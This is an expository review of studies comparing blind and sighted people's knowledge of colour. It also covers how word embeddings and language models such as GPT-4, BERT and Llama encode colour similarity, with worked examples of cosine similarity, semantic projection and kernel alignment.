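*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments that give the most direct comparison between knowing facts about colours and understanding their causes. Barratt (2021) describes all three in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Twenty people born blind and 19 sighted people took part.

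The participants named a common colour for each of 54 things. These were natural things (such as strawberries), artifacts whose colour matters to their function (such as stop signs), and artifacts whose colour does not (such as cars and books). Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while practically all of the sighted participants did. Hauptman and colleagues report the same split on whether polar bears are white.

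The researchers compared the groups across all 54 things using the same diversity index as in the animal study, this time counting the colour words people gave for each one. If all 19 sighted participants say "yellow" for a banana, *D* is 1. If ten of 20 blind participants say "yellow" and each of the other ten says something different, *D* is (10 × 9) / (20 × 19), or about .24. If the other ten all say "green", *D* rises to (10 × 9 + 10 × 9) / (20 × 19), or about .47. The index measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a group in which everyone said bananas were blue would also score 1. "I don't know" counted as a word, though few participants said it.

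The blind participants agreed with one another much less than the sighted participants did. Within both groups, agreement was higher on the colours of natural things and of artifacts with functional colours than on those of cars or books, which have no usual colour. But the gap between the groups was about as large for each of the three kinds; a person can know that a stop sign's colour matters without knowing that it is red.

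The result for bananas is surprisingly poor compared with the 2007 results, in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately. The wording may be partly responsible. For 30 of the 54 things, the researchers asked for "one common color", and "green" is a correct answer for a fruit that is sold both green and yellow. But the sighted participants heard the same questions, and hardly any of them needed a second colour for bananas. Both studies had small samples, and people born blind probably differ a good deal in how many such facts they have learned.

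The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same kind, picked at random, were to have the same colour. A person can answer this without knowing the colour. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understand, just as the sighted do, that two bananas will probably match and why. Blind and sighted participants both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and were much less confident about two cars or two books.

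To check whether these answers merely reflected a belief that natural things are more alike than artifacts in every way, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. Here the pattern reversed in both groups. Participants expected drivers to use their cars in the same way, but thought that two people might do quite different things with a leaf. They must therefore have had a more specific idea of what varies and what doesn't.

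The researchers also asked about invented objects, so that sighted participants would have no advantage from having seen them before. They told participants to imagine an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with green gems called Enlies, used as a source of power, and yellow devices called Kanpas, which spray odourless chemicals around the home. Participants then judged how likely the next gem or device was to be the same colour.

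The table compares people's confidence that two things would match in colour with their confidence for artifacts whose colour doesn't matter. The figures are odds ratios calculated from the study's estimates. A ratio of 10 means that the odds of giving a rating above any particular point on the scale were ten times as high as for those artifacts.

| | Sighted | Born blind |
|---|---|---|
| Real natural things | 74 | 27 |
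| Real artifacts with functional colours | 17 | 27 |
| Invented natural things | 12 | 11 |
| Invented artifacts with functional colours | 11 | 19 |

The two groups answered similarly about the invented objects, and neither difference between them was statistically reliable. For the real objects, the blind participants distinguished less sharply between natural things and cars or books, and this difference was reliable. Perhaps the sighted participants were thinking of the many strawberries they had seen, while the blind participants had only their general understanding, which was all either group had for the invented objects. But the groups were small, and a modest difference could still exist for invented natural things, where the results are compatible with a true odds ratio for the blind group between about half and about double the sighted group's.

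### Why things have their colours

In the last experiment, participants explained in their own way why things have the colours they do. Their answers ranged from one to 165 words. Four coders who did not know which participants were blind sorted the explanations into nine types, and an explanation could belong to more than one. One participant said wedding dresses are white partly because white is associated with purity and partly because customers want it, so the coders counted this as both convention and taste.

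Barratt reports that the groups gave broadly similar explanations. For natural things, about a third of participants in each group said that the colour is just that way, and a similar number mentioned a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For artifacts with functional colours, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said the colour makes the thing easier to see. The groups differed more over artifacts such as cars, where aesthetic choice made up 64 per cent of explanations in one group and 44 per cent in the other.

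An explanation can be sensible even when the colour is wrong. A Johns Hopkins University press release about the study mentions the answer that polar bears are black to absorb heat. Black things do absorb more heat from sunlight than white ones, and polar bears need to keep warm. But polar bears are white, which can be explained equally well as camouflage in the snow. Since either colour would make sense, reasoning alone could not have supplied the right one.

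A blind person has to learn and remember facts like this one separately for each kind of thing. Blind people evidently do learn some of them, since Hauptman and colleagues note that most agree that school buses are yellow, which nobody could work out from first principles. But a person who understands what colours are for can apply that understanding to things she has never heard anyone describe. Even if she has never heard that stop signs are red, she can work out that they ought to match one another, because drivers need to recognise them quickly. She can acquire that understanding from talk about many different things, so missing any one conversation matters much less.

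However, the comparison is somewhat unfair, because naming colours is harder than judging which things match. To name colours, people have to choose among a dozen or so words for each of the 54 objects, but to judge matches well they only need to tell three kinds of object apart. A blind person might do this with a rule of thumb, such as "natural things match, made things don't, and official things are an exception", without knowing anything about causes.

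A finer comparison among the artifacts is some evidence against this. A separate group of people rated how important colour is to what each artifact does. Across the 20 real artifacts, these ratings correlated with how strongly participants expected two of the same kind to match in colour, at .60 for the blind group and .55 for the sighted group. Both groups' expectations therefore followed the importance of colour at least roughly. Across the nine invented artifacts, the correlations were .57 for the blind group and .73 for the sighted group, but with so few objects the blind group's figure could be due to chance.

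### How many colours a thing has

Hauptman and colleagues asked people how many colours various artifacts are likely to have, a question that is harder to answer with a simple rule. People rarely mention how many colours an instruction manual has, so few participants can have heard the answer. Participants could also disagree far more than when choosing among three kinds of thing, because they could give any number.

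The researchers chose 30 pairs of similarly shaped artifacts. One member of each pair benefits from having many colours and the other does not. They paired a fairy tale book with an instructional manual, for example, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Different colours help people tell the flavours of candies apart and help a storybook hold a child's attention, but they do nothing for a painkiller and may distract someone following instructions. Twenty sighted people who did not take part in the main experiment rated how helpful many colours would be to each artifact's function.

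The 19 participants born blind gave higher estimates for artifacts that benefit from many colours, and the difference was as large as in a sighted group of the same size. The helpfulness ratings predicted both groups' estimates about equally well, with correlations of .82 for the blind group and .84 for the sighted group. The groups also agreed on which colours these artifacts tend to have. Both mentioned red, blue and green more for storybooks and candies, and black and white more for manuals and painkillers.

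A third group of 40 sighted people served as a standard. The average sighted participant's estimates correlated with this group's at .72, and the average blind participant's at .59. This difference is real but much smaller than the one for the colours of animals, where the correlations were .53 and .12.

The researchers made the test even harder by comparing the artifacts within each pair. People predictably expect more colours in storybooks than in manuals, but judging whether the difference is greater for books than for capsules is harder. The two sighted groups' average differences correlated at .86, while those of the blind and sighted groups correlated at only .51. People born blind share the sighted group's general understanding of which things are colourful and a good part of the detail, but certainly not all of it.

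Participants' explanations suggest why blind and sighted people's estimates sometimes differ. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Sighted people can consider an object's purpose and also remember examples, which may have colours that serve no purpose or lack colours that would. Blind people have to rely more on purpose, so their estimates should differ most from sighted people's when an object's purpose does not predict its colours.

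### The same question for GPT-4

Hauptman and colleagues also put the questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only, though its training may have included images. Overall, its estimates correlated at about .5 with those of the average participant, blind or sighted. People agreed better with one another than with the model. Part of that gap may be noise, because the researchers measured agreement between people by comparing each person with the average of 40 sighted people, which is steadier than the single model's answers they used for the other comparison.

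Like both groups of people, GPT-4 gave higher numbers to artifacts that benefit from many colours. It agreed more with one group than the other only when the researchers looked at the differences within pairs.

| Differences within the 30 pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sighted group with the other sighted group | .86 |
| Blind group with GPT-4 | .60 |
| Blind group with sighted group | .51 |
| Sighted group with GPT-4 | .23 |

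The correlation of .23 between GPT-4 and sighted people was too small to distinguish from chance, but with only 30 pairs, the true figure could be anything from slightly below zero to about .5. A rough test on the published correlations suggests that GPT-4 agreed better with the blind participants (.60) than with the sighted (.23). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. If pictures had shaped the model's answers, they would presumably have brought them closer to those of sighted people, so the result at least fits a learner that relied mostly on words.

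Hauptman and colleagues take the overall pattern to mean that people and models learn from language in partly different ways. One reason is that GPT-4 has retained far more descriptions than a person hears. It correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, animals whose colours few people have ever heard anyone mention. It could therefore estimate the colours of a storybook from descriptions of storybooks, without considering what the colours are for, while a person has more need to reason from purpose. The model also made at least one error that nobody in either group of participants seems likely to make. It gave scrapbooking tape an enormous number of colours, so far from its other estimates that the researchers left it out of their graphs.

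We cannot tell from GPT-4's explanations how it reached its answers. For the fairy tale book, it mentioned illustrations that make the stories more engaging, which sounds like reasoning from purpose. For the manual, it began "Most I've seen", although it was supposed to have learned from text alone. Sighted people often write such things when describing objects' colours, so a model can learn the phrase along with the facts. A blind participant who says that bright colours attract children could also be repeating something she has heard. But she could judge which Enlies or Kanpas would match without having heard anything about them.

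## How text can carry knowledge of colour

Some sentences state facts about colour directly, such as "school buses are yellow". Text also holds information about colour that no single sentence states, in the pattern of which words occur near each other. Researchers can measure how much information about colour this pattern holds by training a program on it alone and comparing the results with people's judgements.

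### Learning a word from its neighbours

In the 1950s, linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves can guess that it is a leafy green vegetable, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

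A word embedding puts this kind of guess on a numerical footing. It is a list of numbers standing for a word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, and mathematicians call such a list a vector. The simplest way to make one is to count neighbours. Suppose the only text in the world is these eight sentences:

*The fire glowed red. The fire was hot. The ice looked blue. The ice was cold. The water was blue. The water was hot. The water was cold. The sky was blue.*

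Each of the four rows is a short vector showing how often one colour or temperature word shares a sentence with each of the words "fire", "ice", "water" and "sky".

| | Fire | Ice | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The usual measure of how similar two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

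cos(**v**, **w**) = Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / (√Σ*v*ᵢ² × √Σ*w*ᵢ²).

With counts like these, the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the words have no neighbours in common. It is 1 / (1 × √2), or about .71, for red and hot, and 0 for red and cold. It is about .82 for blue and cold, and about .41 for blue and hot.

Linguists say that words have first-order co-occurrence when they occur near each other, as in "red hot". Words have second-order co-occurrence when they share neighbours, as "red" and "ripe" do if one sentence mentions red tomatoes and another mentions ripe tomatoes. No sentence in the example contains both a colour word and a temperature word, so all the information the eight sentences contain about how colour relates to temperature comes from second-order co-occurrence.

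Most of the studies below used programs that learn by prediction instead of keeping a table of counts. The best known is word2vec. It starts by giving every word two lists of random numbers, typically a few hundred long, one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour. Then it reads. On reaching "a red tomato", it takes the target vector **w** for "red" and the neighbour vector **c** for "tomato", multiplies them number by number, and adds up the products to get **w**·**c**. From this it calculates how likely the two words are to occur together:

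*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−**w**·**c**)).

If **w**·**c** is 0, *P* is .5. Since "tomato" did occur next to "red", the program raises *P* by adding η(1 − *P*)**c** to the vector for "red", where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This moves "red" towards "tomato", and the lower *P* is, the further it moves. The program adjusts the vector for "tomato" in the same way, and also moves "red" away from a few words picked at random. Whenever "ripe" occurs next to "tomato", the program moves "ripe" towards "tomato" too. After many steps, "red" and "ripe" lie close together, even if they never occur in the same sentence.

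The phrase "red hot" adds comparatively little to the measured similarity between "red" and "hot", because it moves the target vector for "red" towards the neighbour vector for "hot", and researchers often compare only the two words' target vectors.

### A scale from cold to hot

The cosine between two words combines every way in which they are alike into one number. In the toy example, blue scores .41 with hot only because both occur with water. Cold also occurs with water, so the score is not evidence about temperature. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, point out that people compare things more flexibly, judging dolphins and alligators to be similar in size but very different in how dangerous they are.

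Their solution is to build a separate scale for each feature. Subtracting the vector for "small" from the vector for "large" gives a direction in the space of words, and an animal's position along that direction estimates its size. van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, applied the method to colours. They measured how hot or cold "blue" is by

cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**).

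In the toy example, **hot** − **cold** is (1, −1, 0, 0). Water contributes nothing to the difference because it occurs equally often with both words. Red now scores about .71 and blue about −.41, which places red on the hot side and blue on the cold side, although none of the eight sentences mentions the temperature of a colour.

The choice of opposites affects the result. Grand and colleagues used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine possible lines between them. On average, each line lay at an angle of 57 degrees to the average of the other eight. The lines were much closer to each other than lines for unrelated features, which were nearly at right angles, but they were far from perfectly aligned. The colour studies used only one pair of opposites per scale, so their estimates probably contain some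 noise from the choice of words.

### Rating colours as hot, angry or unripe

The human judgements came from Saysani, Corballis and Corballis (2021), in *Seeing colour through language*. They asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, all native speakers of New Zealand English, to rate nine colour words (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, black and white) on 17 seven-point scales. Each scale ran between two opposites, such as cold and hot, calm and angry, unripe and ripe, or light and heavy.

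These ratings measure what people associate with a colour, not whether they know which colours are similar or what colour objects are. Someone could know that people associate red with anger and blue with cold without knowing whether purple lies between red and blue, or which fruits are red.

The two groups' average ratings were very similar, but people born blind agreed less with one another. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, measured agreement within each group with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gives identical ratings and about 0 if one person's ratings don't predict another's. They then tested how well positions calculated from text predict the ratings. To calculate the positions, they trained fastText, a program related to word2vec that also learns from fragments of words, on the fiction in a large collection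 of American English. The effects in the table are in standard deviations, so an effect of .40 means that when a colour's position calculated from text is one standard deviation higher on a scale, people's ratings are .40 standard deviations higher.

| | Born blind | Sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group | .35 (.29 to .42) | .49 (.43 to .55) |
| Effect of text, first analysis | .46 (.34 to .57) | .68 (.59 to .77) |
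| Effect of text, later analysis | .33 (.24 to .41) | .40 (.37 to .43) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals. The later analysis added 130 American students to the sighted group but used the same 12 blind people, so the fall from .46 to .33 for blind people must come from how the researchers did the analysis. Text clearly predicted sighted people's ratings better than blind people's in the first analysis, but in the later one the ranges overlap and the difference may be small.

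Text predicted sighted people's ratings better than blind people's, even though blind people have only language to go on. The blind group disagreed more among themselves, which limits how well anything could predict their ratings, and sighted people wrote most of the text. If the later figures were ordinary correlations, text would account for about 11 per cent of the variation in blind people's ratings and 16 per cent in sighted people's. That is enough to show that the text contains relevant information, but any one person's answer depends mostly on other things.

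The gap in agreement between the two groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. When van Paridon and colleagues gave the same scales to 100 sighted students online, agreement was only .27, lower than among the blind people Saysani and colleagues had tested. The original blind group also varied more in age (18 to 69, against 21 to 35 for the sighted group), which may have increased their disagreement.

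The colour information in text extends well beyond a few strongly associated pairs of words, such as "green" and "unripe". Van Paridon and colleagues tested this using a large survey in which people read a word and gave the first words that came to mind. Eighteen per cent of those who read "unripe" answered "green". When the researchers controlled for such strong associations, the effect of text fell only from .68 to .58 for sighted people and from .46 to .37 for blind people.

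Fiction predicted people's ratings better than any other kind of text, including a collection of web pages about ten times as large. Novels often describe people turning blue with cold, green with jealousy or red with anger. Transcripts of speech did worst, but they came largely from news programmes and radio interviews, and people probably talk about colour more, and more vividly, at home. The result therefore may not count against the idea that blind people learn these associations by listening. Students who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to those calculated from fiction. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that reading the same school books and watching the same programmes may already have made students' associations about as similar as reading could make them.

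Sighted people may also answer such questions more from convention than from looking. When 30 students rated the colours for themselves and then predicted how others would rate them, the two sets of ratings correlated at .98. If sighted people are reporting what people in general think of red, it is less surprising that people born blind can do so too.

### Whether red is heavier than yellow

In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 blind and 46 sighted people a single question, in Italian or French: which is heavier, red or yellow? All the blind participants had been completely blind since before the age of three and reported no memory of colours, though some may not have been blind from birth.

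The published statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind participants chose red. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them is reliable. There were only two possible answers, so people who guess will choose red half the time on average. The results are therefore what we would expect if 38 sighted and 16 blind participants had the association and everyone else guessed.

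The blind participants fell behind the sighted only on the question about colour. When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, 38 of them said sour, compared with 32 of the sighted, so they were not simply worse at strange questions. Barilari and colleagues conclude that language can teach the association between colour and weight and that seeing colours strengthens it. Another possibility is that sighted people pay more attention to what they hear about colours, because they have more use for it, and so learn more from language too.

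### Deleting sentences

If an embedding learns from text that blue is cold, it should be possible to identify the sentences responsible by removing candidates and retraining. Van Paridon and Lupyan tried this in three ways with the fiction collection.

First, they deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "His lips were blue with cold". This removed about 1 per cent of the text and did not measurably change how well the embedding predicted people's ratings.

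The researchers then looked for words that might link a colour to an adjective. They asked 100 sighted students questions such as what is both red and fast, and kept the 242 answers that at least two students gave for the same pair. "Ice", for instance, links blue with cold, and "banana" links yellow with ripe. Deleting every sentence that contained one of these words removed 31 per cent of the text and greatly weakened the predictions of both blind and sighted people's ratings.

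In the toy example, removing the two sentences about ice leaves blue with only water and sky as neighbours, cold with only water, and hot with fire and water. Blue's position on the scale from cold to hot is then exactly 0, and the text no longer gives any reason to think blue is cold.

Van Paridon and Lupyan's other deletion is evidence that removing the 242 linking words did not harm the embedding just by taking out nearly a third of the text. They removed every sentence containing one of the ten words closest in meaning to each colour or scale word, which took out 80 per cent of the text but did less damage. They could not delete all second-order co-occurrences, because words like "the" occur with nearly everything and hardly any sentences would have remained.

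They also altered word2vec to record each colour's position after every training step. This showed which sentences had moved "blue" most towards its final place between hot and cold. The thousand most influential sentences contained "cold" 447 times, "hot" 326 times and "blue" 303 times. Each had at least one of these words, but only a few had more than one. One influential sentence describes cold seaside air that smells of fish and pine, without mentioning blue. Presumably it moved "cold" towards words about the sea, which "blue" was already near.

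These experiments show where an embedding gets its associations, but not that people born blind get theirs in the same way. If people answered by thinking of the word that links a pair, we would expect their ratings to vary less for the pairs whose linking word was most widely agreed on, but Van Paridon and colleagues found that they varied slightly more. Unlike the program, blind people also know by touch that fire is hot and ice is cold, so they need to learn from language only that fire is red and ice is bluish.

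A better test would change what people hear and then measure what they learn. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* calls for such experiments, in which researchers control how often a colour occurs with a concept.

### The dispute over animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny, who ran the experiment in which people sorted animals by colour, shape and skin texture, argued that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. In 2019, two groups of researchers wrote to the journal that had published the experiment to object. Both groups argued that what people simply pick up from language plays a larger role.

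Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan showed in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that a program that cannot reason can reproduce part of what the participants did. They measured how close each animal's name lies to words such as "feathers" and "skin" in embeddings trained on text. The resulting similarities between animals correlated with how people had sorted them by shape, texture and colour, though text contained much less about colour than about shape. The embeddings also grouped animals roughly as biologists do, so Lewis and colleagues asked how blind people learn that an ostrich is a bird in the first place.

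They added a second case from an earlier study, in which blind and sighted people judged the meanings of verbs such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". The two groups' judgements correlated at .90. The embeddings correlated at .63 with blind people's judgements and .59 with sighted people's.

Kim and her co-authors accepted that language is probably a key source of blind people's knowledge of appearance. In their *Reply to Lewis et al*, they dispute how people learn from language. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embedding. The embedding matched people fairly well on shape but not on texture, while blind and sighted people agreed closely on both. It also made errors that no person made, such as classing goldfish as feathered. On colour, it predicted the blind participants' sorting better than the sighted participants'. Kim and her co-authors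 suggest this is because blind people, like the embedding, tended to group related animals together even when sorting by colour.

This is good evidence that people born blind did not learn about animals as that embedding did. It is weaker evidence against learning from word patterns in general, because a better program trained on more text might make fewer such mistakes. Lewis and colleagues showed that a learner that only tracks words can get this information, but not that blind people learn that way. The two positions are also closer than they sound. If a blind person learns from language that an ostrich is a bird and that birds have feathers, she still has to infer that ostriches have feathers.

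### White elephants and black sheep

The other letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colours* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), was about colour. Kim and her co-authors had relied on the fact that sighted people easily describe animals' colours when asked. Ostarek and his colleagues checked whether sighted people do so without being asked, by searching 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals in the experiment.

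For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often with the animal was not its usual one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "grey elephant". Only 25 per cent of the colour words used to describe the animals gave the typical colour. Ostarek and colleagues attribute this to efficient communication, in which people rarely mention what their listeners can take for granted, such as that a ball is round.

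Blind people's poor knowledge of animals' colours is therefore no evidence against their learning from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues also call it circular to explain blind people's knowledge by inference from kinds, because people have to learn about the kinds too, probably from language. But the explanation isn't circular if people learn about the kinds from language and infer the rest.

In their *Reply to Ostarek et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny used the same counts to argue against the idea that blind people learn by counting. Someone who gave each animal the colour she had heard with it most often would be right about at most seven of the 30 animals. The blind participants varied a good deal, but they were more likely to name an animal's typical colour than an untypical one. They had evidently not taken talk of black sheep, the Pink Panther or the Red Lion Hotel as evidence of the animals'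 colours.

Kim and colleagues suggest that listeners interpret what they hear. A listener can infer from "this crow is white" that crows are usually some other colour, and learn from "crows are black" what that colour is. A program that only counts which words occur together treats both sentences alike, because each pairs crows with a colour. A program that takes account of the rest of the sentence might learn the difference, so the bias towards unusual colours prevents learning by simple counting, but not necessarily by every method of learning from text.

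Subtitles are also a poor guide to what blind people hear, because screenwriters write for audiences who can see what is on screen. If speakers leave out a colour because their listener can see it or already knows it, they have more reason to mention it to a blind listener. Nobody in the exchange measured how people talk to blind friends and relatives, but Marmor's blind students said they had learned about colours largely from chance conversations.

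Text-trained models do not have such conversations, and some make the errors that the subtitle counts would suggest. According to Hauptman and colleagues, *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found that smaller language models sometimes choose "green" as the colour of a banana. Writers have more reason to mention a banana's colour when it is green than when it is yellow. Larger models readily give the colours that sighted people would, so they must have some way to recover typical colours from text, even though writers often leave them out.

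## Colour structure in text-trained language models

Larger models do well with typical colours, but this does not show whether they have also learned which colours are alike. Researchers look for this colour similarity structure in two ways. Some compare the numbers inside a model with a perceptual colour space, and others ask the model which colours are alike and compare its answers with people's. The internal numbers match colour space only weakly, but some models' answers come close to those of sighted people.

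### Comparing internal states with colour space

A language model first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers much like a word embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the numbers based on other words in the text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's internal state for that word. Layer 0 is the starting list, which does not depend on the surrounding text.

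The simplest comparison uses only distances. A researcher chooses some colour terms, takes the model's state for each term at one layer, and computes the distance between each pair of states (often 1 minus their cosine). For each pair of terms, she also finds the CIELAB distance Δ*E* between the colours they name. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of *n* terms, so 18 terms give two lists of 153 distances, and the score is the rank correlation between the lists. Since she adjusts nothing to improve the match, a high score means the states themselves are arranged like the colours.

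Kernel alignment is a variant that first turns every distance *D* into a similarity,

*K*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*D*ᵢⱼ² / 2σ²),

where σ is the median distance in the table. Two items at the median distance have a similarity of about .61, and two items three times as far apart have a similarity of about .01. It therefore hardly matters whether two very different colours are three or four times as far apart as the median. The researcher centres each table of similarities, by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average, and rescales it so that its squared entries add up to 1. She then multiplies the model's table by the colour table, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is 1 if the tables are identical and near 0 if they have nothing in common.

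A trained linear map is an easier test to pass. Researchers fit the map to predict the CIELAB coordinates of some colours from the model's states, then test it on colours left out of the training. It predicts each coordinate, such as lightness, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A state may contain thousands of numbers, and the map can give zero weight to those unrelated to colour. Its success therefore shows that the state contains information about colour, but not that similar colours have similar states.

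*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) describes a still more flexible method. A small neural network takes a model's state for a speaker's description and is trained to predict which CIELAB colour the speaker meant. Such a network can bend and fold the space of states as well as stretch it, so its success would reveal even less about how the states were originally arranged.

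### Eighteen common colour words

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues carried out the first full test in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common terms. They placed each term in CIELAB by averaging the positions of the samples that people had given that name. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained only on text. To get a model's state for each term, they put the term into 366 simple sentences like "the skirt is red" and averaged the resulting states.

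The researchers scored the match with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of comparisons that the two lists order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. BERT scored .24 and ELECTRA .23, each at its best layer. A τ of .24 means that the model and colour space match about 62 per cent of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The match is weak but real, since the correlations no longer differed reliably from zero when the researchers shuffled which colour went with which term.

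The colour structure also appears in simpler models. FastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, scored .23, and a table of how often each colour word occurs within three words of other words scored .17. Among four smaller versions of BERT, scores rose from .08 for the smallest to .16 for the largest.

Most of the match with CIELAB seems to come from broad groups of colours. Violet's nearest neighbours in BERT include purple, lavender and pink, as they do in CIELAB, and its most distant include olive and black. But the order of colours within these groups did not match consistently. The answers of Shepard and Cooper's six blind adults showed much the same pattern.

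The linear map's results look much stronger, but much of this success may be due to the people who named the samples. With BERT's states, the map explained .76 more of the variance in CIELAB coordinates than it did after the researchers had shuffled the colours, and with ELECTRA's it explained .78 more. Abdou and colleagues gave each sample a state by averaging the states of all the names it had received. A sample that half the people called blue and half called green therefore got a state midway between those for "blue" and "green", whatever those states were, and the map could correctly place it midway between the two colours. The test samples also mostly shared their names with training samples.

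The scores fit this explanation. When BERT received each colour word without a sentence, the average correlation across its layers was .01, so its states were not arranged like the colours. The linear map still scored .73 on average with these states, and between .70 and .72 with tables of neighbouring words. The shuffled control doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, because shuffling the colours also breaks the link between the samples and the names people gave them.

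Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched colour space better than cool ones on both measures. The researchers connect this with earlier work showing that people communicate warm colours more efficiently. Suppose a speaker has a colour sample *c* in mind and says a word *w*, and a listener has to guess the sample. The average surprise for that sample is

*S*(*c*) = Σ_w *P*(*w*|*c*) log(1 / *P*(*c*|*w*)),

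which is low when speakers agree on a word that few other samples share. Warm colours tend to belong to objects people care about, and cool colours to backgrounds such as sky and grass, so people may have developed more precise words for warm colours. The higher a sample's surprise, the worse the map placed it, but the correlations were only .12 to .17. Part of the reason may lie in the vocabulary itself. English speakers call a very wide range of samples "green", and even a perfect state for "green" could not indicate which of them someone had named.

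Colour words also matched colour space less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases such as "Red Army", and better if they described many different nouns. Appearing more often in direct statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not improve a word's match. This agrees with van Paridon and Lupyan's finding that deleting sentences that link a colour directly to an adjective did little harm to a word embedding.

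### Figurative colour names

*Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) tested a wider range of colour language than eighteen everyday words. It used nearly a million colours that visitors to a website had named, with names such as "NYC Taxis", "Vomit Milkshake" and "True Form of Sadness". The models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, had also learned only from text. Their internal states generally matched colour space poorly, and the match got worse as the names became more subjective.

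The linear map scored almost as well for names without a colour word (.38 with BERT) as for names with one (.40), presumably because words such as "banana" and "taxi" also indicate a colour. It did worse when the names were more varied. Among yellowish colours, it scored .81 for names about the sun, .74 for bananas and .53 for taxis, but only .45 when one map covered all three. Within one family of names, the map needs to learn only how a few words change a shade. A single map for all the names would work well only if the model represented colour in much the same form whatever the name was about.

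The researchers also gave the models pairs of names and asked for the missing comparative, as in "rotten meat red is *darker* than ripe red pepper". Each prompt included several completed examples, and the models ranked their guesses. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked the right answer second would score .5. The models did well, scoring between .68 and .88 on the yellowish names, and subjective names were no harder than plain ones. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models have learned some relations between colours that they cannot translate into positions in colour space. But a model could also score well by always guessing common comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter", so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often each comparative was the right answer.

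### Alignment from layer to layer

In October 2026, the same three researchers studied newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. They applied kernel alignment to every layer of five text-only models (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and of PaliGemma 2, which was also trained on images. The inputs were 8,521 mostly plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and a more figurative set of 21,364 in six languages. For each description, the researchers averaged the model's internal states across the words.

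Alignment with CIELAB ranged from about 0 to .2. It was highest in what the researchers call the early-to-intermediate layers, though for the descriptions the peak fell between layers 0 and 6, in models with 26 to 42 layers. For the plain English descriptions, alignment in Llama, Mistral and Qwen peaked at layer 0, before the model had processed any context. By the last layer, alignment had usually dropped by more than half, and in Qwen by almost nine-tenths.

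The researchers think the later layers discard information about how colours look because these layers prepare the prediction of the next word. The word after "dark green" depends more on grammar and topic than on how similar green is to blue. They also found that alignment was lower in layers where the states varied along fewer directions, which would allow fewer fine distinctions. This is a correlation between layers, and nobody has yet altered the states to test whether varying along fewer directions causes the lower alignment.

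Alignment was much higher for descriptions with one of the 11 basic colour terms, such as "red" or "green", than for those without one, such as "dull teal".

| | Basic term, best layer | Basic term, last layer | No basic term, best layer | No basic term, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | .41 | .09 | .10 | .03 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | .40 | .16 | .10 | .06 |
| Llama 3.1 | .36 | .13 | .09 | .05 |
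| Mistral | .37 | .07 | .09 | .04 |
| Qwen2.5 | .31 | .06 | .07 | .03 |

The figures for the smaller Gemma come from only 27 descriptions of each kind. The researchers infer that text carries perceptual structure mainly when it mentions these familiar categories. But shared words could produce part of the effect. At layer 0, the state for "dark green" is the average of the lists for "dark" and "green", so it is automatically close to the state for "light green". The two colours also tend to be close in CIELAB. A model could therefore score fairly well without any information about whether green is closer to blue or to red.

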